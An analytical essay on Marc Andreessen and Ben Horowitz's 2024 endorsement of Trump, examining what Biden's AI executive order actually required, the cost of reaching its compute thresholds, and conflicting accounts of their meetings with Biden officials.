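# Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 Trump endorsement and the dispute over Biden's AI policy

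## The endorsement and the executive order it attacked

On 16 July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley, endorsed Donald Trump for president on their podcast. Their case was almost entirely about technology policy. They argued that President Joe Biden's policies on taxes, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence threatened American startups. On AI, their target was Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and prominent Democratic donor, rejected their description of the order, as did many Democrats and AI safety advocates. Much of the dispute is about what the order required, which is mostly clear from its text.

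### The two founders and their agenda

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.2 billion, according to a profile in The Free Press. In 2009 he and Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, as Axios noted in *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024). The venture capital firm, known as a16z, buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few of them become very large. By 2024 it had invested heavily in crypto and held stakes in the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral, as DL News reported in *A16z founders tout Trump's crypto cred in endorsement*. The policies the two men complained about therefore affected their own investments.

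Both described themselves as long-time Democrats. Andreessen later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had backed Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry and Barack Obama, and Fortune (2024) added that he voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. But he publicly supported the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012, as Axios noted in *Tech leaders line up behind Trump* (2024). Horowitz wrote in late 2023 that the firm's people were "non-partisan, one-issue voters", a line SiliconANGLE quoted in *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). Their issue was whether a candidate favoured new technology.

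The fuller statement came eleven days before the endorsement. On 5 July Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, gave the name "Little Tech" to technology startups, as opposed to large established companies, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to them. Their theory of how the harm happens is regulatory capture. A company that has grown dominant, they wrote, enters politics to obtain rules that it can afford to follow and its newer rivals cannot, and the result in one market after another has been a cartel with government protection. They listed six grievances:

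- investigations and prosecutions aimed at the blockchain industry;
- the beginnings of the same treatment for AI;
- pressure on banks to drop disfavoured startups;
- obstacles to the sale of startups to big companies;
- federal purchasing that favours incumbents;
- a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains.

That list has one sentence on AI, and the essay does not mention the 2023 order or name Biden or Trump. The founders promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party.

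Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) presented *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of "The Ben & Marc Show," as a discussion of the agenda and of which candidate served it better. The episode was about 90 minutes long and came out three days after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said, and he apologised to his mother. He also admitted that he was no expert on other areas of government.

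In *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, Chapman and Allison (2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz both planned significant personal donations to groups supporting Trump, separate from anything the firm gave. They were already among the ten largest donors of the 2024 election. Most of their earlier donations had gone to Fairshake, a political fund that backs or opposes candidates of either party based on their position on crypto. The firm had given Fairshake $44 million. Andreessen later gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump funds, according to The Free Press's count from public records.

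### Taxes and crypto

Andreessen called a tax proposal "sort of the final straw", Hetzner reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. Under existing law, owners pay tax on an asset's rise in value only when they sell it. A founder whose shares have gone from nothing to $150 million owes nothing on the gain until a sale, and if the founder dies still holding the shares, income tax may never be due on the gain.

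The Biden Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the total income of people with a net worth above $100 million. Total income would include unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets a person still owns. The tax would phase in, with the full rate applying only to people worth more than $200 million.

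Suppose a founder owns a quarter of a company that investors have valued at $600 million, paid nothing for the shares, and has no other income or wealth. On paper the founder is worth $150 million. A 25% tax on that would be $37.5 million, but the phase-in limits the bill to half of the wealth above $100 million, or $25 million. The founder could pay it in nine yearly instalments of about $2.8 million and later credit those payments against the tax on a sale.

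That is still a lot of cash for someone whose wealth is in shares that are hard to sell. Andreessen argued that founders would have to sell parts of their companies every year to pay the tax, that talented people would take a salary at Google instead, and that venture capital "just ends". He also expected later governments to lower the $100 million threshold and raise the rate.

The Treasury's text addresses much of the worry about cash. A taxpayer with less than 20% of their wealth in tradeable assets would count as "illiquid" and could leave all other assets out of the calculation. The founder in the example would qualify and would owe no minimum tax on the private shares, but would face an extra charge of at most 10% of the gain when eventually selling them. The option would not help a founder whose company had gone public, but that founder could at least sell shares on a stock exchange.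 The proposal's wording cannot settle Andreessen's prediction about future thresholds. Only Congress could enact the tax, and according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish client notes, most of Biden's tax proposals were unlikely to advance in 2024 because Republicans controlled the House.

The crypto complaint concerned things that had already happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, had brought many cases against crypto companies under Gary Gensler, the chair Biden appointed. Horowitz said the agency had sued, "I think, over 30 of our companies". DL News reported that count without checking it. Biden had also recently vetoed a measure to make it easier for banks to hold crypto for their customers, although some leading Senate Democrats had voted for it. Andreessen called all this a "brutal assault on a nascent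 industry". Hetzner noted that neither man mentioned that regulators had increased their scrutiny after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, exposing fraud.

Andreessen called crypto a "foreshadowing" of their third complaint, AI. Tax may have been his final straw, but the founders spent roughly 20 minutes on AI and its regulation, compared with 15 on crypto and 13 on tax, according to the time stamps on the video, which FinTech Weekly carried. About eleven of the AI minutes were on the 2023 order, which Andreessen said would put an AI cartel in place. He also described a private conversation with Biden officials that alarmed him.

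### What the 2023 order required

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot make new law, so any duty it puts on a private company must rest on a power Congress has already granted. Most of the 36 pages of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) assign agencies tasks with deadlines, such as writing guidelines for testing AI systems, speeding up visas for AI specialists, studying the effects on jobs, and looking for discrimination by automated systems. Section 4.2 is the part that applied directly to AI developers.

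In the order, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models that learn from broad data, generally without human labelling; have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns); are useful across a wide range of settings; and perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards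 for users.

The companies had to report on three matters:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the finished model), and how they guarded them against theft;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

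The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already done for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and a model's ability to copy itself.

A definition based on what a model could do is hard to apply before the model is built, so the order set reporting thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. Until further rules were issued, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

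Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, connected by fast links, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so they would take longer.

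These thresholds could change. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set no minimum for the thresholds, so a startup far below them in 2024 might not stay below them. The Secretary could also raise them as computing grew cheaper.

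Biden's order called for a consultation on open weights, which a developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify the model, but imposed no rule on them. It describes both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, such as how easily users can remove safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to gather views and send the president a report with recommendations. The deadline was 26 July 2024, so the question was still open when the founders recorded their episode.

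Several clauses in the order favoured the companies that Andreessen and Horowitz said they were defending. Biden told agencies to use their powers to promote competition in AI, address concentrated control of key inputs, and stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals. He also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules for these purposes. The order directed the Small Business Administration to favour AI projects in some of its programmes, with up to $2 million in prize money for startup accelerators, and started a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power and data. Its visa provisions covered startup founders, and *The Little Tech Agenda* also calls for more high-skilled immigration. The sums were small, and much of the language only told agencies to consider or prioritise something, but these clauses do not fit easily with the idea that the order was written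 for the incumbents.

Under the order, a company that passed 10²⁶ operations had to inform the government and could then carry on. The order contained no licence requirement, and it did not ban the training of any model, cap the computing a developer could use, forbid the publication of weights or give an official the power to block a release. The heading for this part of the podcast video, which describes an order "limiting math operations in AI", is wrong on that point, as is Hetzner's summary that the order regulated who could operate supercomputers. The order did commission advice that might have led to firmer rules. For instance, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

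### The promise of repeal

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began saying he would scrap it (Fortune, 2024). By the time of the podcast, repeal was party policy. The Republican Party (2024) wrote in its platform, "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". It accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" and offered instead "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The AI plank contained nothing more, so it did not identify the ideas, though the order's sections on equity and civil rights are the most likely candidates, or specify whether developers would still have to report anything. Defense One (2024) noted that the order had by then produced safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI and a rule against discrimination in health programmes.

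Convention delegates adopted the platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, one day before Andreessen and Horowitz released their episode. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Biden left the race on 21 July 2024, five days after the two men endorsed Trump, and Vice President Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate. In October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to her campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that he presented the donation as personal because the couple had known Harris for years.

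## Did the order threaten startups?

Andreessen and Horowitz think governments should regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed. Andreessen explained the idea to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, January 2024). He argued that the government never regulated microchips, operating systems or databases as technologies, and that most uses of AI already fall under some law. A drug designed with AI, for example, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration like any other drug.

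The 2023 order did not follow that principle, because its reporting duty depended mainly on how much computing a developer used in training, regardless of what the model was for. On the July podcast, Andreessen said the result would be an "OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries. As Hetzner summarised the argument, only companies like Microsoft and Google had computers on the scale the order described, so rules for such computers would in effect give them control. Andreessen wondered whether officials were ignorant or malevolent.

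Startups were far below the order's thresholds in 2024, but Andreessen expected falling prices to change that. "Things that today look very hard and expensive are going to get very cheap," he said, as quoted in Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump*. If a threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, small companies will eventually cross it.

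The founders also complained that officials ignored distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. This can give the small model much of the large one's ability with far less computing. The complaint is a fair criticism of computing thresholds as a safety measure, since a dangerous model might fall below them. But it does little to show that the order hurt startups, because startups that relied on distillation would be less likely to have to report.

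Finally, Andreessen said Trump understood that the United States had to beat China in the AI race and could not hamstring its own technology companies. Horowitz said Europe had eliminated almost all of its innovation by regulating new technology before it had done any harm.

### From "quite benign" to a cartel

Andreessen had been much milder about the order six months earlier, in January. He told Cowen that what it directly commanded was "quite benign" and that officials had considered measures far more hostile to the technology. The text of the order did not change between January and July, and the government was already applying its reporting duty when he spoke to Cowen. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January, four days before the interview, to the companies it thought were developing the largest models. By July,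 however, Andreessen was also citing his alarming private conversation with Biden officials.

In a January interview, Andreessen objected to a different part of the order, which he said had encouraged about 15 agencies to bring AI under their control in undefined ways, some of them without clear authority. He expected a long period of confusion. His concern is reasonable for small companies, which may not be able to afford lawyers to follow 15 agencies. But agencies that apply existing law to AI in medicine, lending or hiring are regulating how AI is used, which he recommended in the same interview.

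The firm restated its position in September 2025 in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, complained that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as a call for no regulation at all. He wanted governments to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws against people who use AI to break them. His colleague Collin McCune said that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules written for a company with a thousand compliance staff. Perault added that many of the startups a16z invests in have no general counsel.

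Perault also says people often tell him not to worry about proposed rules like those in the 2023 order because they would cover only three to seven companies. This does not reassure him, because a16z wants startups to be among the companies building the most advanced models. His argument is better than the one about cartels because it holds even if the rules don't cover small companies yet. A startup that hopes to compete with OpenAI has to consider the rules it will face if it succeeds.

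Perault and McCune were most worried about licensing. They recalled that in 2023 both officials and AI companies had suggested requiring developers to get permission to build advanced models, as operators must for nuclear plants. McCune said that nuclear regulation had left the United States with two or three new plants in 50 years, and that treating AI similarly would mean losing to China. The 2023 order did not create a licensing system, although McCune blamed it for encouraging bad state bills. Horowitz has continued the related campaign for open models. In Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he called them critical for security, innovation and competition.

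### The replies

Hoffman called himself "a 95%-98% supporter" of the order at an AI conference within a month of its signing, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023). He had recently met Biden. He liked the reporting, the red-team tests and companies' voluntary safety commitments, which he thought the government might eventually enforce through the Defense Production Act. Almost all the other panellists endorsed the order too.

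Hoffman disliked the idea that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should watch the AI industry for anti-competitive conduct. "Startups are not being impeded right now," he said. He was talking about the power of OpenAI and the largest technology companies, so the remark is weak evidence about the burden of reporting. He was also objecting to one of the parts of the order meant to protect small companies from large ones.

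Hoffman went further in July 2024, when he told CNN that he hoped Harris would replace the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, who had brought competition cases against large companies, including Microsoft. *First Trump, now Harris* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders both defended Khan. The senators and Hoffman were on the same side in the election but disagreed about whether startups needed protection from big companies.

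Hoffman made a broader case for Harris in the New York Times that August. According to the excerpts in the blog post *Reid Hoffman in the New York Times*, he credited the Biden administration with record stock prices, low unemployment and new factories for semiconductors and batteries. He also quoted a 2023 speech in which Harris rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Capelouto (2025) reported in *Railing against 'woke AI' hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says* that he praised the 2023 order again in April 2025. Hoffman said that bioterrorism and cybercrime deserved more attention than the political slant of chatbots. Like Andreessen, he worried about falling behind, saying that autocratic states were putting AI to use much faster than democracies.

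The White House mainly argued that the order made progress safer. Its science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, had spent about half her career in Silicon Valley, mostly in venture capital. She said in Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024) that the purpose of managing AI's risks was to be able to seize its benefits. In the week of the podcast, the newsletter Transformer quoted her as saying she was not aware of any company that had reached the computing threshold for reporting, though she thought one soon would.

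AI safety advocates were blunter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly review of AI news, argued in *AI 73 Openly Evil AI* (2024) that the order limited nothing and only required developers to announce what they were doing. He accused the founders of bad faith for describing training a huge model as "math", since everything a computer does is math in that sense. He slightly understated the reporting duty, but he was right that the order did not restrict training. He also agreed with the founders that Biden's tax proposal would be a disaster for startups, so he was not simply taking the Democrats' side.

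Others who worried about AI thought the order did too little. The NonZero Newsletter called it "pretty toothless". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had written a model bill that would have made developers get permits in advance, and Mowshowitz called the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful. The founders' warnings about licensing therefore had some basis, since some people in Washington wanted it, but the order did not include it.

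### What it costs to reach the threshold

Whether a startup could reach 10²⁶ operations depends mostly on money. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A developer might get 40% of that speed in practice and rent each chip for $2 an hour.

Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million. The threshold for computing clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals the full speed of 100,000 of these chips. A developer that used all of them at 40% of full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

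The $140 million covers one successful training run. It leaves out staff, data, failed runs and smaller experiments, so building such a model would cost more. Prabhakar put the cost of computing for the leading models of 2024 "in the billion dollar range". Even $140 million was out of reach for nearly all startups. World Labs, an AI company backed by a16z, had just raised more than $100 million, Transformer reported. It could have spent all of that on a single run without having to report the model.

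A week after the podcast, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, or 38% of the threshold. Under the same assumptions, that would take about 26 million chip-hours and cost $53 million. Meta reported using about 31 million hours, so the estimate is a little low.

But Andreessen's argument was about later years. The table shows how the $140 million would fall if the price of computing halved every two years or every year. Both rates are assumptions.

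| Year | Price halves every two years | Price halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 2026 | $70 million | $35 million |
| 2028 | $35 million | $9 million |
| 2030 | $17 million | $2 million |
| 2034 | $4 million | $0.1 million |

At either rate, a fixed threshold would reach well-funded startups within a few years and ordinary ones by the mid-2030s. Andreessen was right about that. But better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so a startup that only wanted to match the best models of 2024 might never come near 10²⁶ operations.

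A startup that raises enough money can also cross the threshold. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. If the order had still been in force, xAI would have had to report. It had raised about $12 billion in 2024, some of it from a16z, and could surely have afforded to do so.

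Despite these problems, a computing threshold can pick out the models most likely to be dangerous. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a model's performance corresponds to the amount of computing used to train it, with occasional surprising leaps. Developers also know before training roughly how much computing they will use. Laws about use, by contrast, mostly apply after someone has done harm, and they do nothing to prevent the theft of a model's weights.

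### What the Commerce Department did

The department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024. A company would have to report every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. If it stopped such work, it would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. Breaking the rules could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

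The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the rule to take them 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. Departments have an incentive to underestimate the cost of their own rules, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be tiny next to that of a $140 million training run. The largest firm the department counted as a small business had $47 million in annual revenue, so a run at the threshold would cost about three years of its revenue.

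The proposal did less to address Andreessen's worry about the future. The department accepted that more companies would pass the thresholds as AI advanced. It said that updating the thresholds might limit the number, but gave no schedule or formula for the updates. Its first changes raised the minimum speed of the links between machines in a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters, but also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, which could bring in others. Startups would have had to trust later officials to keep raising the main threshold. A formula tied to the price of computing, or to the largest models of the day, would have largely removed the problem. Trump revoked the order before the department made the rule final.

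The administration moved towards a16z's position on open weights. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department published the report that Biden had requested. It advised against restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The advice mattered to startups, many of which build products on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. The report left later limits possible, but the fear that Biden was about to ban open models turned out to be wrong.

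The best evidence for the founders' view came in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to most countries. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights and was based on export law, not the 2023 order. Still, within 15 months the government had begun using a reporting threshold to require licences. Andreessen and Horowitz had warned about this kind of growth in regulation, although nobody needed a licence to build or release a model at home, only to send one abroad.

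### Who stood to gain

Both sides stood to gain or lose money. Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI, in which a16z held a stake, would have been a leading member of any AI cartel and had itself called for stricter regulation. If the order had protected the leading companies from competition, a16z would have lost on some of its investments and gained on others. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which had an interest in keeping open models legal.

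The American Edge Project, a group that received $38 million from Meta in 2019 and 2020, also argued that AI regulation would harm small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Transformer found that the group spent at least $150,000 on Facebook advertisements making this argument between February and June 2024.

Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and described himself as "first money in" at OpenAI, through his foundation. He has since launched a startup that uses AI to discover drugs. Microsoft and OpenAI could easily afford to comply with the order, and both might have suffered from the stronger competition enforcement that he opposed. Hoffman had given $7 million to a leading Democratic fund in 2024. Andreessen now advises Trump on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

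## What Biden officials said, and what drove the endorsement

In July, November and December 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz described their talks with Biden officials. In each account, officials expected large companies to dominate AI and startups to have little place in it. The accounts differ on whether the officials were predicting this or planning it.

### Three accounts of the meetings

On the July podcast, Andreessen said officials had told him and Horowitz that the government once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to mathematics. Horowitz said people in the "inner core" of the White House "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to build big models. In that passage, he was mocking the officials' certainty, not accusing them of wanting to keep startups out. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt,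 quoted the remark at length in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

Horowitz also said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. He did not attribute the remarks about startups to any of them.

Andreessen went further in an interview with Joe Rogan, released on 26 November, three weeks after Trump won. *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he said officials had set out plans for "basically just full government control" in meetings "this spring", and had told him not to bother starting startups because "there's no way they can succeed" and "there's no way we're going to permit that to happen". Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that. "You endorse Donald Trump," Andreessen answered,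 in a clip shared by the conservative blog Power Line (2024).

Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss a fuller account in December. He told her that officials "said flat out to us" not to fund AI startups, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). By his account, they said AI would be limited to two or three big companies, which the government would control and protect from competition. When he objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public, he said, officials replied that the government had made entire branches of physics secret during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics underlying AI if it decided it needed to.

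TechCrunch dated the meetings to May 2024, which fits what Andreessen told Rogan. It also noted that outsiders did not know whom he had met or how the others would recall the discussion. He came closest to claiming that he was repeating the officials' exact words when he said "flat out". His best-known phrase, that the government would "basically wrap them in a government cocoon", sounds like a paraphrase. He described the staff as young, "radicalized" and "out for blood". If junior staff made the remarks, they may not have been speaking for Zients or Raimondo.

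Weiss was a friendly interviewer. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in her company.

### Altman, Sullivan and Sacks

Later that December, Weiss asked Sam Altman about the account. Altman runs OpenAI, which would almost certainly have been one of the two or three protected companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told her, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with officials and other AI companies, and nobody had proposed anything like that. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to try.

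Altman had an obvious reason to deny being offered a place in a cartel, but he was not protecting Biden's officials. Although he praised Raimondo, he called the administration as a whole "not that effective", and he had just confirmed a $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund. His denial covers only the meetings he attended, so officials could have said something different to Andreessen, but they could hardly have controlled two or three companies without telling those companies at some point.

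Altman also told Weiss that safety rules for the most powerful systems should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others". He meant that smaller companies should be left alone. A venture capitalist who heard the same from an official could easily have concluded that the government had already picked the winners.

In January 2025, three days before he left office, Sullivan said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Andreessen had told him that a national security adviser should think not only about AI's dangers but also about whether people around the world use AI applications that run on American technology or on another country's. Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point". He was describing one conversation, and he neither confirmed nor denied what his colleagues had said in others. The White House had not replied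 when Fortune asked about the Rogan interview.

Sullivan and Andreessen may both be right. In July 2023, a year before the endorsement, Andreessen told Rogan that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, as Fortune (2023) reported. In one, he said, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them, but once somebody mentioned China, officials became supportive. Sullivan's conversation was about competition between countries, so it was probably one of the supportive ones.

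Sullivan's other remarks to Axios make Andreessen's alarm easier to understand. He said that private companies now held so much capability that there would have to be "a new model of relationship" between them and the government. It might consist of guardrails and some support, or of "something more ambitious than that", and he said people were still working out the answer. A venture capitalist who heard officials talk this way in May 2024 could reasonably have worried about where it would lead.

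But Sullivan did not seem to want a market of two or three companies. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he listed the concentration of wealth and power among AI's main economic risks and said he had consulted investors and AI sceptics as well as the heads of the leading laboratories. By then he was out of office and Andreessen's story was well known, so the interview is weaker evidence than a document written at the time would be.

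The story resurfaced on 1 March 2026, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, replied "True" to a video of the Weiss interview. He added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as soon as the administration ended. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that took his side. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company tried to limit its military use.

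Sacks was not in government in 2024, and his post contained no new evidence about the meetings. Officials who later joined Anthropic may well have shared its views on the dangers of AI, but that does not show that they told Andreessen to stop funding startups or planned to protect their future employer.

### Could the government classify mathematics?

The president's ordinary power to classify information covers what the government owns, produces or controls. It does not reach the discoveries of a private company that is working on its own account. Nuclear research is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called "restricted data". It includes all data on three subjects, unless the government has declassified them:

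- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The data is restricted no matter who produced it. A physicist who works out a new bomb design alone at home has restricted data as soon as the design is on paper, and passing it on can be a crime. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

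In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

An official who told Andreessen that the United States had once made parts of physics secret was correct, although most nuclear physics stayed public. But the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The government can keep some patent applications secret under a different law, and it can restrict exports. Neither power would let it stop American researchers from using the mathematics of AI. To do that, it would have needed a new law from Congress, where Republicans controlled the House.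 Much of the mathematics was also already in textbooks.

Even by Andreessen's account, the threat was also conditional. He had said that governments cannot restrict mathematics, and an official replied that a government had once restricted physics. The official may have been making a debating point rather than describing a plan.

### Forecast, plan or invention

Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, suggested in June 2026 that either officials had forecast a market with few companies and Andreessen took this as a threat, or Andreessen made the story up. Sacks thinks Andreessen was right.

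Biden officials may well have been making a forecast. Training was so expensive that many people in 2024 expected only a few companies to build the most advanced models, and an official could have told an investor in good faith that startups would not be among them. Horowitz described such a prediction in July. But a forecast cannot explain the line about not permitting startups to succeed, which is a threat if Andreessen quoted it accurately. As investors, he and Horowitz also hear predictions about startups regularly and should be able to recognise one.

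If there was a plan, the administration did little to carry it out. About two months after the May meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights, although such restrictions would have been an obvious early step towards limiting AI to a few companies. Biden's competition officials were pursuing some of the large companies that the plan would have protected. TechCrunch noted that the administration's public measures were less drastic than what Andreessen described, although it wrongly presented the 2023 order as voluntary commitments. The licences in the export rule of January 2025 fit his account better. Some officials may also have wanted much more control than Biden approved.

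Andreessen and Horowitz seem unlikely to have invented the story entirely. Horowitz had also been in meetings with officials, and the two men first told the story on a podcast during an election campaign, when the White House had strong reason to contradict them. But they also had reasons to exaggerate, and the version with the cocoon came after Trump had won, when Andreessen was helping him choose officials.

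Someone in the administration probably told Andreessen and Horowitz that startups had no future in the most advanced AI, and spoke loosely about how tightly the government might have to control it. Andreessen then seems to have described these remarks as settled policy. A note or recording from the meetings could easily show that this account is wrong.

### How much did AI policy matter?

Andreessen explained the endorsement differently at different times. In July 2024 he called the tax plan the final straw. In November he told Rogan that the meetings had led to the endorsement, although Hetzner thought crypto regulation was Andreessen's main reason for leaving the Democrats. In December he told Weiss that the AI meetings had played a key role.

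The timing suggests that the AI meetings were a more likely reason for the endorsement than the tax. Biden had proposed a minimum tax on the very rich every year since 2022, and the government's legal campaign against crypto companies was well under way before 2024. The AI meetings were new that spring, and came between his mild remarks about the order in January and his attack on it in July.

But Andreessen had been moving away from the Democrats for years. In an interview with the Hoover Institution in January 2025, he described what he called "the Deal" between Silicon Valley and the Democrats of the 1990s. Under it, an entrepreneur who built a company, got rich and gave the money away would have the public's admiration and the government's support. He thought this began to break down in 2013, when young employees pushed social media companies to police hate speech and misinformation.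 By 2018 or 2019 he had serious doubts, and he called the four years after 2020 "completely insane".

Andreessen told Weiss that he had spent about six years rethinking his politics. One influence was James Burnham, a former communist who argued in the 1940s that a class of experts was taking charge of modern societies. He took from Burnham the idea that a small elite always rules, even in a democracy. Anyone who believes that will be quick to see a plan for control in what officials say. Andreessen had also published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. The meetings probably hardened his opinion and may have settled the timing of the endorsement, but he had largely formed that opinion before them.

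Masnick thinks the founders' real motive was access to power rather than policy, and he points to how much of the July episode they spent on who would meet them. Horowitz complained that they had tried and failed to see Biden. They had asked at least six times to see Gensler, the SEC chair, and even a man who had shared an office with him at MIT could not arrange it. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club about ten days before they recorded the episode. Horowitz also knew Trump's daughter Ivanka and her children, who had recently been at his house.

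Masnick's best evidence comes from Jason Calacanis, a technology investor who tried to explain Silicon Valley's support for Trump to the journalist Tim Miller. Asked why investors had been so upset with Biden, he said, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He argued that business people like transactions, and would rather flatter a president and get a chance to shape the rules than deal with one who ignores them. Calacanis stressed that he was explaining this attitude, not endorsing it. He was also talking about business people in general, so his remarks are not direct evidence of what Andreessen and Horowitz thought.

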